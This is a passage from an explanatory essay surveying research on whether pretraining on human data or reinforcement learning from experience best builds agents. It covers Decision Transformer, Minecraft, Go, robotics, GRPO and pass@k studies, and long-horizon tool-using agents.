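R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. A transformer, the type of network used in GPT models, learns to predict each action from everything before it. If the action is a choice between buttons, the loss is the same as in language pretraining.

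To use the trained network, an operator enters the starting state and the return they want, say 5. The network predicts the action that would come next in a recording with that return, so the desired return works much like a prompt. The agent takes the action, lowers the desired return by any reward it receives, and repeats the process from the new state.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding the shortest path through a network of nodes, where every step earns a reward of -1 until the agent arrives. They trained a model only on random walks, with no expert examples. When they asked it for the highest possible return at each node, it produced shortest paths. Some of the random walks had taken short routes by chance, and their higher returns identified those routes.

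The main tests used simulated bodies that have to run or hop, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Over nine sets of recordings, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method based on temporal differences, averaged 63.9, and imitating all the recordings regardless of their returns averaged 46.4. Decision Transformer was also tested on four Atari games and was competitive with CQL in three. In the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 against CQL's 104, on a scale where a professional player gets 100.

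Much of Decision Transformer's success looks like selective imitation. When Chen and colleagues trained a network to imitate only the best recordings, it often did about as well. The transformer may not matter much either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small ordinary network that receives only the current state and the desired return matches Decision Transformer on most of the running tasks. Decision Transformer shows that a training method from language modelling can produce a controller, but it gives no evidence that knowledge from text helps, because its weights started out random.

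#### Luck and missing combinations

Asking for a high return can go wrong when chance affects the outcome. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out the policy that this kind of training approaches with unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took action a in state s, and P(g | s, a) is how often the return g followed. This is Bayes' rule again, with the recorded behaviour as the prior.

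Suppose a machine has two buttons. The good one gives a reward of 1 on 90 percent of presses and the bad one on 10 percent, but the player in the recordings pressed the bad button 90 percent of the time. Wins from the good button (0.1 × 0.9) and wins from the bad button (0.9 × 0.1) then each make up 9 percent of the recordings. An agent trained on these recordings and asked for a return of 1 will therefore press each button half the time and win half the time. Always pressing the good button would win 90 percent of the time, and a method that compares the average reward of each button would choose that button.

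Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a similar case with a safe choice that always pays 1 and two gambles. One of the gambles also pays 1 half the time, but it loses 2.5 on average. If the recordings contain each choice equally often, a third of those that end with a payoff of 1 are lucky gambles. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 should then average −0.17. In the experiment it averaged −0.02, while CQL got 1.0. The return-conditioned agent also did worse than CQL at the number puzzle 2048, though it did better at Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random. Paster and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by grouping recordings in a way that carried no information about luck and labelling each one with its group's average return. They point out that the problem doesn't show up in the usual benchmarks because almost nothing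 in them happens by chance.

Another failure can occur even when nothing is random. One recording might take a fast route from home to a bridge and then wander off, while another wanders to the bridge and then goes straight to the station. Temporal difference learning can join the good halves because it learns from the second recording that the bridge is valuable, which makes the fast route there valuable too. A network that predicts actions from total returns may need a complete recording of the good journey. In one case constructed by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps, which is ten billion for a task of twenty steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this failure as "the central limitation" of the approach, though it also covers newer variants designed to deal with it.

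These results favour Sutton's value functions over pure sequence prediction for learning from mixed recordings, but they don't show which weights the network should start from.

### Wikipedia and random tokens

In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) trained a network the same size as Decision Transformer to predict Wikipedia text, then trained it on the recordings of running bodies. They also trained GPT-2, a much larger language model from OpenAI, on the recordings. The network pretrained on Wikipedia averaged 78.3 and GPT-2 averaged 80.1, compared with the 74.7 that Chen and colleagues had reported for random starting weights.

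The gain in speed was larger. On each of three tasks, Decision Transformer took about three hours to come close to its best score, while the network pretrained on Wikipedia took 36 to 48 minutes, not counting six hours of pretraining. Reid and colleagues foresaw a future in which "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL".

Their comparison of scores was not very strict. They copied the baseline scores from the earlier paper, stopped training early, and ran each experiment with only three random seeds. They also added terms to the training objective, one of which pulled the network's representations of states and actions toward its representations of words. Not every kind of pretraining helped. A network pretrained to generate images pixel by pixel got an average score of 3.7.

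Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, then added the control that this design had lacked, a network pretrained on meaningless data. They generated long sequences from a vocabulary of 100 tokens, using a random table of the probabilities that each token would follow another. They trained a network to predict the next token in these sequences, then trained it on the running tasks. In an even simpler version, they drew every token independently, so the network could learn only that all tokens were equally likely. They ran each experiment with 20 random seeds on 12 sets of recordings.

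| Pretraining data | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |
| Tokens from the random table | 73.6 |

The scores typically varied by about 5 points between seeds, so the order of the middle two rows is unreliable. But Wikipedia clearly had no advantage over nonsense. Pretraining with the random table took a quarter as many updates as pretraining on Wikipedia and about 3 percent of the computation. Even a thousand updates, one-eightieth as many as for Wikipedia, raised the average to 70.5. Making each token depend on the previous two or five tokens, to resemble language a little more closely, did not improve the scores further.

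The effect also appeared in a quite different kind of agent. Wang and colleagues pretrained an ordinary network on made-up states and actions for about five minutes, then trained it with CQL. This raised the agent's average score from 78.0 to as much as 85.6. They suspect that pretraining made the later optimisation smoother, and think it unlikely that anything the network learned about the random data was useful for running.

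A network pretrained on Wikipedia may well learn faster than one with random weights, as Reid and colleagues measured. But the newer result undermines the explanation that knowledge of language carried over to control.

But these experiments were also poorly suited to showing a benefit from text. The Wikipedia network had only three layers, and its task was to set the joint forces of a simulated body many times a second. Few Wikipedia articles contain information useful for that task. A task that people describe in words would be a fairer test of what text can contribute.

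### Household tasks

In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) trained agents in VirtualHome, a simulated home, to achieve goals such as putting two apples in the fridge. The researchers turned the goal, the objects in view and the agent's earlier actions into English sentences, passed them through GPT-2, and trained the network to pick the next action. The training examples came from a planning program that had access to information hidden from the agent.

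The agents were tested on familiar tasks and on new combinations of familiar objects. For instance, the training goals included plates and fridges, but never a plate in a fridge.

| Agent | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 weights, trained further | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Random starting weights | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-2 weights, kept frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |

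Comparing the top two rows shows the effect of pretraining on text, which gave no advantage on familiar tasks but added 11 percentage points on new combinations. The 43.6 percent improvement in the paper's summary is relative to agents with other kinds of network, so it mixes the effects of pretraining and network design.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the words mattered. They randomly swapped every word in the vocabulary for another, so that an instruction to put a fork on the table became a string of unrelated words. This reduced success on new combinations from 22 to 19 percent with 500 examples. With 20,000, the agent did as well with the swapped words as with the original ones, at about 59 percent. It could learn the new meanings from the examples and still benefit from the pretrained weights.

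Li and colleagues concluded that language modelling produces representations that are useful for goals and plans in general. Wang and colleagues' experiment raises the possibility that pretrained weights are simply easier to train. Li and colleagues didn't test an agent pretrained on random tokens, so they can't rule this out. However, the network with random starting weights had no trouble learning the familiar tasks and fell behind only on new combinations, so easier optimisation is a less obvious explanation here than it is for the running bodies.

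In a further experiment, Li and colleagues removed the planner's examples. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then failed every task with the same kind of network, presumably because it almost never found a complete solution by chance. Li and colleagues therefore relabelled failures as successes at other tasks. If the agent was supposed to put an apple in the fridge but left it on the table, they stored the attempt as a successful example of putting an apple on the table. An agent trained this way completed 47 percent of familiar tasks, and further training with PPO raised this to 54 percent. So PPO did need a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, but the agent could learn one from its own experience with the help of hand-written relabelling rules. This method is closer to what Sutton recommends than to copying people.

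### Minecraft from video

In Minecraft, an open-ended video game, a player starts with nothing and has to gather materials and make tools. In the OpenAI project *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) built an agent that plays Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. There is plenty of video of people playing the game, but it doesn't show which keys they pressed.

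Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions. From about 2,000 hours of this, they trained a model to infer the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This was much easier than predicting what a player would do, because the later frames showed what happened next. The model got about 91 percent of key presses right. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second network to predict each action from past frames alone.

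This network is a generative model of behaviour, not of video as its name might suggest, and was trained by imitation learning on a very large scale. On its own it was a mediocre player, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour while the paid players made 5.44.

Baker and colleagues then trained agents with reinforcement learning in ten-minute games, rewarding them for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent with random starting weights got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that attacks at random half the time has a 0.5⁶⁰ chance, or about one in 10¹⁸, of getting one in 60 actions. The agent that began from the pretrained network reached a reward of about 13. Another, which was also trained on videos of the early game before reinforcement learning, reached 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent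 of games, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. For people with the same goal, the figures were 57, 15 and 12 percent.

This experiment gives measured results for a task like the invented twenty-step one in the dispute between Sutton and Patel. It also shows a limit of the prior. The agent that reached 13 could build a furnace but never learned to smelt iron in it, and Baker and colleagues think this was because the pretrained network almost never smelted iron. They also found that progress stalled early without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy, probably because the agent forgot skills it would need later while it was learning to chop trees.

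The pretrained agents used more computation in total, since training the full pretrained model alone took nine days on 720 graphics processors. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because an agent that never sees a reward gains little from more of the same practice. The comparison is strong evidence that a model of human behaviour can help build a goal-directed agent. But it is not direct evidence about language models, since the network learned from key presses and images. Baker and colleagues used words only in a preliminary experiment, in which players' spoken commentary made the agent weakly steerable.

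### Why Go came out differently

Go is the best-known case in which human data stopped being useful. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began with random play, outperformed every earlier version of AlphaGo after 40 days of playing against itself. Its Elo rating was above 5,000, compared with about 4,800 for Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

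The DeepMind team also trained the same kind of network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse, and the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. This shows that lower prediction error need not make a better agent. If experts share a bad habit, for example, a network that copies it predicts their moves better but plays worse.

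It doesn't show that starting from human data harms an agent that goes on to practise. Master is the more relevant comparison for that question because it began with human games and then improved through self-play. Master ended up somewhat weaker than AlphaGo Zero, but the programs also differed in other ways, including Master's use of hand-designed input features, so we can't attribute the whole gap to human data.

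Unlike Minecraft, Go has a perfect simulator and a clear score, and it gives a program something to learn from in the very first game, because one player wins even when both play at random. A random player in Minecraft may never get the first log. In Go, the program's opponent also improves at the same rate, so the program keeps winning about half its games. The rules let it work out exactly which position follows each move, so it can search ahead before choosing and learn from the results.

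The Minecraft agents played about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or 25 years of play, which is possible only because many copies of the game can run at once. A robot in someone's kitchen can't practise this way, and a person has to clean up after each failed attempt. Zhu gives the lack of easy resets and accurate simulators as a reason to begin with knowledge from other data. So in Go, the advantage of starting from human play disappeared because better experience was easy to generate. On this evidence, the claim about the starting point is most plausible for tasks where a machine can practise easily and can detect when it has succeeded.

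### Agents and robots since 2025

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues described DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. It learned a world model from its own play and practised inside it. However, it had simpler controls than Baker and colleagues' agent, with single commands for crafting, and blocks broke faster. Learning from scratch was therefore impossible in 2022 partly because the earlier agent had to use a mouse and keyboard.

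Its successor, Dreamer 4, went back to human recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained a model to predict Minecraft video from past frames and actions, using about 2,500 hours of recordings from the OpenAI project. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the predicted video. The agent did not play the real game until its test, where it used mouse and keyboard actions and found diamonds in 0.7 percent of hour-long games.

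Dreamer 4 generates what happens next, which Baker and colleagues' network does not, so it serves as the simulator that Minecraft recordings lack. It also did better than an agent that the team made by training Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, to imitate the same players. Part of that advantage may come from Dreamer 4's practice, since the Gemma agent only imitated. Still, a world model was a better basis for an agent than a language model here, even though people have written at length about Minecraft's rules.

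SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, by contrast uses Gemini, the company's main language model, to play many different 3D games from the screen and follow spoken or written instructions. The company reported that SIMA 2 completed roughly twice as many tasks as the first SIMA, which wasn't built on Gemini. But the two agents also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from language pretraining. SIMA 2 can also follow new instructions in a game it has never played, whereas Dreamer 4 learned a fixed set of tasks in one game.

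Robot experiments come closer to a controlled test of web data. In 2023, Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model pretrained on web text and images and training it to output robot movements as tokens. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the company's previous robot model. The team also trained the same network from random weights on the robot data alone, and it performed very poorly. This supports the claim about usefulness, but the network may have been too large for the amount of robot data, and a smaller one trained from scratch might have done better.

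In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested how much each type of training data contributed to its π0.5 robot model, which is meant to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never seen, by removing one type at a time. Without web data, the model did about as well on full household tasks, but it was much worse at picking up requested objects of kinds that weren't in its robot data. This seems reasonable, since captioned pictures can teach a robot what a colander looks like but not how hard to grip it. Even the version without web data began from a model that had already learned from text and images, so the test probably understates what web data contributed.

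By 2026, some robot researchers had turned to what Zhu calls world-action models, which predict both what a robot will see and what it should do. These models can learn from ordinary video as well as from recordings that include a robot's actions, which are much scarcer. If robots built on them overtake robots built on language models, the claim about the starting point will be right for robotics. But Sutton might not welcome the reason, because these robots too would begin by learning to predict data that someone else collected.

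## Experiments that add reinforcement learning to a language model

Sutton conceded to Patel that a language model can have the goal of finding a proof. Developers give a model such a goal by letting it attempt problems and rewarding it when it succeeds. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards if a program can check the result, either by comparing the answer with a known one or by running code against tests. The base model is the pretrained model before this stage. Many base models are public, along with versions trained further on rewards, so outsiders can compare the two to study what the rewards added.

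### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

Developers normally train a base model on many worked solutions before they start rewarding it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that step because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They asked the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, regardless of how it reasoned.

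At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the share of attempts that were correct rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average for human competitors. The model also began to write much longer solutions, checking its work and starting over in some of them.

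The company used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If three of the four had been correct, each success would have received about 0.58 and the single failure about −1.73, so an attempt has more effect when its result is rarer.

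The training objective limits how much one lucky attempt can change the model. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The attempt contributes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A to the objective, where A is the advantage and clip(ρ) is ρ restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a correct attempt adds nothing more to the objective once it has become 20 percent more likely. DeepSeek also subtracted a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, but it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to where it began.

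Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare a result with a value function's estimate. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which avoids training a second network. But if all four attempts at a question fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. With 16 attempts, the chance that all fail or all succeed depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds.

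| Success rate of one attempt | Chance that all 16 fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| One in a million | 99.998% |

If the model had started with random weights, nearly every group of answers would have earned no reward, much as the Minecraft agent without pretraining earned almost none. DeepSeek didn't need human solutions in the second stage only because the model from the first stage could already solve about one in six AIME problems.

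### What Yue and colleagues measured

A jump from 15.6 to 77.9 percent could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these with a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. With n recorded attempts, of which c are correct, the estimate is

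pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the record are all wrong.

An invented example shows how pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. A base model solves each of two problems on 1 percent of attempts, so its pass@1 is 1 percent and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92 percent. After training, it always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 50 percent and its pass@256 falls to 50 percent. The model is now far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

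Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics and tested it on problems it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other algorithms gave similar results at 150 steps. Across several model families, and on mathematics, programming and visual problems, the base models caught up with the trained ones as the number of attempts grew, and usually overtook them. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME given many attempts, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

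A model that makes hundreds of attempts may guess a number correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had solved six problems for which they could clearly judge the solutions, and five of these had at least one solution they considered valid. One of the two examples they print is less convincing than they suggest. The problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items, and the model correctly answers 73. But it gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905, which cancels the first error. The method was right, so the answer wasn't a blind guess, but the errors suggest that a base model's pass@k score partly reflects luck. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and the pattern there was the same.

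Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models, and that the base models limited what current training could achieve. In their explanation, the pretrained model steers attempts toward sensible text, without which there would be almost no rewards, but this also keeps the attempts close to what the model would have written anyway. Programs that learned Go from random play had no pretrained model to guide them, so they were not limited in this way.

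Training a small model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one did widen the range, raising its pass@k above the base model's at every number of attempts. This result fits poorly with Sutton's view, since imitation added something that learning from reward did not. It also fits poorly with the claim that the success of reasoning models proves that language models now learn freely from experience.

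### Reports of abilities the base model lacked

In these comparisons, a model "could not solve" a problem if it failed in a few hundred attempts. A language model gives some probability to nearly every string of tokens, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. The disagreement is therefore about how rare a solution can be before training fails to find it.

The length of training should matter. If a model solves a problem 0.1 percent of the time, about one in 63 groups of 16 attempts contains a success, so a short run may never learn from a problem that a longer run would. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, argued that prolonged training can make this happen.

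*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes invented families of programming problems on which the base model failed even with many attempts. During training, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost perfect. There must have been some rare success or partial credit during the long flat stretch, because a group-relative update has no signal to use when every reward is exactly zero. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Their trained models handled more numbers than the training puzzles contained and built expressions of new shapes.

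Reinforcement learning helped much less in other experiments. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that needed two skills together. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill alone but almost always failed to combine them. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a reason for the split. Its models had to solve chains of three to five algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these chains when earlier training on worked examples had included chains of two, but brought no improvement when that training had included only single problems, even though the models could solve each problem separately. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work in which models learned to combine skills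 from reward alone, so worked examples of short chains may not always be necessary.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, deliberately added a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning. They used 256 attempts per problem to identify those a model could barely solve or just failed to solve. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on the teacher's solutions to 10 problems of each kind, then returned to ordinary GRPO. Pass@256 rose an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models across five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The experiment used very little imitation, only 20 demonstrations a round, but still needed it because problems that a model always fails produce no learning signal.

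### Changing what the model starts with

These comparisons all take the base model as given. To find out how much pretraining contributes, someone has to vary it.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both were initially poor at Countdown puzzles. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 percent of them and Llama about 30 percent.

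Gandhi and colleagues traced the gap to four habits in the models' writing: checking a result, abandoning an approach that wasn't working, setting an intermediate target, and reasoning backward from the answer. Before any rewards, Qwen's text already contained these habits far more often than Llama's. To test whether this mattered, they briefly trained Llama on example solutions that displayed the habits, and it then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with the habits but wrong answers worked equally well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at about 30 to 35 percent, so the benefit didn't come from writing more.

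They also pretrained one copy of Llama on 8.3 million more tokens of mathematical text, chosen and rewritten to include these habits, and a second copy on the same amount of similar text without them. After reinforcement learning, the first copy matched Qwen and the second improved little. Both copies had the extra training, so the content of the text made the difference, at least for Countdown. Earlier experiments had left doubt about whether content matters, because pretraining on random tokens helped a simulated body run as much as pretraining on Wikipedia did. The Countdown result comes from one puzzle and small models, though, and different habits may be useful for an agent that books travel or repairs software.

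Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' pretraining data. They pretrained small models on artificial word problems that needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, the models improved in pass@1 but not in pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only sometimes, improved pass@128 by up to 42 percent on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were far too hard did not produce such gains.

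Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the problems, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. When none or only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data used the new setting, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to it. When 1 percent did, the skill transferred, even to problems of 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had needed only two. The model therefore needed some exposure to the new setting in pretraining, but a small share of much simpler examples was enough.

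This largely reconciles the two positions. Popular mathematics tests cover material that base models have met many times, so training with rewards can add little except reliability. The artificial tasks where new abilities appeared were just beyond what the models could already do. It is still unclear how far repeated training could extend a model's abilities, since each successful round extends them further and may make new problems solvable.

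#### Chess as a test bed

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the moves in human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. A network received a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct.

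Pretraining loss predicted how well a network would solve puzzles after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. The absolute rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, and it was highest after the most reinforcement learning. Networks pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning therefore did not remove the disadvantage of weaker pretraining, at least over the range tested. A language model with 1 billion weights, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

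Shen and colleagues' results also partly support Sutton's side, which favours learning from experience. As the total computing budget grew, the best share for practice rose from 5 percent to 32 percent for one small network. When they extrapolated to networks of other sizes, the best share for practice was between about 20 and 28 percent, which still left most of the computation for prediction.

Because chess positions have few legal moves, Shen and colleagues could track how the moves' probabilities changed. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves the network already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the top three. Such a move was not necessarily rare before training, since one with a probability of 4 percent would appear in about half of all sets of 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning also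 strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose for the larger networks. The networks continued to struggle with lines longer than five moves.

Shen and colleagues did not train a network from random weights on rewards alone, an approach they call impractical for language-model reasoning. AlphaZero showed that self-play from random weights works very well in chess. Their experiment is therefore evidence about how prediction and practice interact, not about whether a chess program needs human games.

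### Long tasks with tools

An agent that searches the web or edits files may take hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Success can then be much rarer than in the twenty-step task. If all 300 actions in a task have to be right, an agent that gets 99 percent of its actions right completes the task 5 percent of the time. At 95 percent, it completes the task about once in five million attempts. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, but on tasks this long even small weaknesses in the starting policy can remove the learning signal.

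Long tasks also make it hard to tell which actions deserve credit. Suppose an agent finds the right document on its twelfth search but fails the task because it misreads a date on its fortieth step. GRPO gives the whole attempt one negative advantage, so the good search becomes less likely along with the misreading. These errors average out only over many attempts, each of which is slow and expensive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, describes this assignment of credit as the central technical problem in training them.

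In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and split each attempt into segments at its milestones. An agent that reached a milestone got credit for the actions leading up to it, even if it failed later. On the longer tasks, this agent succeeded 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.5 percent for one trained with GRPO. The share of attempts that contributed usefully to learning rose from 23.7 to 82 percent. The method suits tasks with recognisable stages, such as household errands, but open-ended research questions may not have such stages.

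Other groups try to recover the missing detail from the final reward alone. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-estimates the worth of each step using what is known after an attempt ends. *Self-Credit* (2026), from work at Meta, has the agent write summaries as it goes and uses them to assign credit to each turn. It reports better results than strong alternatives on difficult search tasks. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses a learned critic, or value function, and warns that such estimates are hard to make reliable when rewards are rare. The value function, a part of Sutton's agent that GRPO left out to save computation, is thus returning in language-model agents as tasks get longer.

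*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that using reinforcement learning to train models on individual skills did not reliably teach them to combine those skills, whereas training on combined tasks improved the individual skills too. It recommends training tool-using agents on whole sequences of calls in which each result determines the next step.

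#### Does acting change the answer about new abilities?

Yue and colleagues had suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might let models go beyond the abilities they started with. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a 7-billion-weight model that could search a small set of documents up to five times. Some questions required a chain of searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality.

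Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of a language model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 200 questions and trained another to imitate expert searches on the same questions. They then gave the original model and both copies 64 attempts at each of 100 new chained questions. The original model solved 77, the copy trained with GRPO solved 81, and the copy trained by imitation solved 73. They concluded that reinforcement learning had expanded what the agent could do and that imitation had reduced it.

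The first conclusion rests on six questions, of which the agent trained on rewards gained five and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. On mathematics problems that neither copy had trained on, the same agent gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how much the counts vary by chance. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. The agent trained on rewards solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't and failed one that the imitator solved, a split that would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. Learning from experience did better than imitation, as Sutton would expect, but both copies began from the same language model. Zhai and colleagues also found that the improvement was mostly in how the agent used the documents it retrieved, and that training on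 rewards had shifted it among strategies it already had.

Five searches are far fewer than hundreds of actions, and Wang and colleagues' household tasks involve dozens of actions. It is still uncertain how these results carry over to work that takes a person days.

### What the rewards leave untested

This evidence weighs heavily against the claim about usefulness. Both sides of the dispute over pass@k agree that the base model supplies most of what the rewards build on. If Yue and colleagues are right that the base model sets the limit, progress in pretraining directly raises what the trained agent can do. The base model still makes the first successes possible if their critics are right. In the controlled studies, changing the pretraining changed the outcome, which is better evidence than a comparison between two finished products. Some of these models learned from chess moves or artificial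 problems, so the general lesson is about learning to predict relevant data, and ordinary text is one very broad source of such data.

These experiments can't test the claim about goals, because the models are no longer pure predictors. They also don't test goals that a model sets for itself, because developers chose every reward. For example, when DeepSeek trained the later DeepSeek-R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, because people found mixed English and Chinese hard to read. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but the company preferred the more readable output.

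The newer methods for long tasks don't change this. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) observes that earlier work on credit assignment mainly spreads "externally provided rewards" over the steps of an attempt. An agent may choose its own intermediate targets, as Qwen did in Countdown, but it keeps those that help to earn the reward it was given. A score for correct answers can't measure whether an agent sets its own goals. A test of that would have to leave the final aim open and check whether the agent settles on one, pursues it, and can tell whether it was worth pursuing.

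## Tests of whether language models pursue the goals they are given

People usually give a language model a goal by writing it in a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the prompt asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the model writes what someone looking for that flight might write, and other software turns the text into clicks. It is hard to tell whether the model has the goal or only imitates someone who has it. Researchers have studied this question by examining both models' behavior and the activity inside their neural networks.

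### Predicting a writer who has goals

Language models learn from text that people wrote for a purpose, and it is easier to predict someone's next sentence if you can tell what they believe and want. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a text predictor can therefore represent the goals of the writer it is imitating without being an agent itself. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to work out what else such an author would believe.

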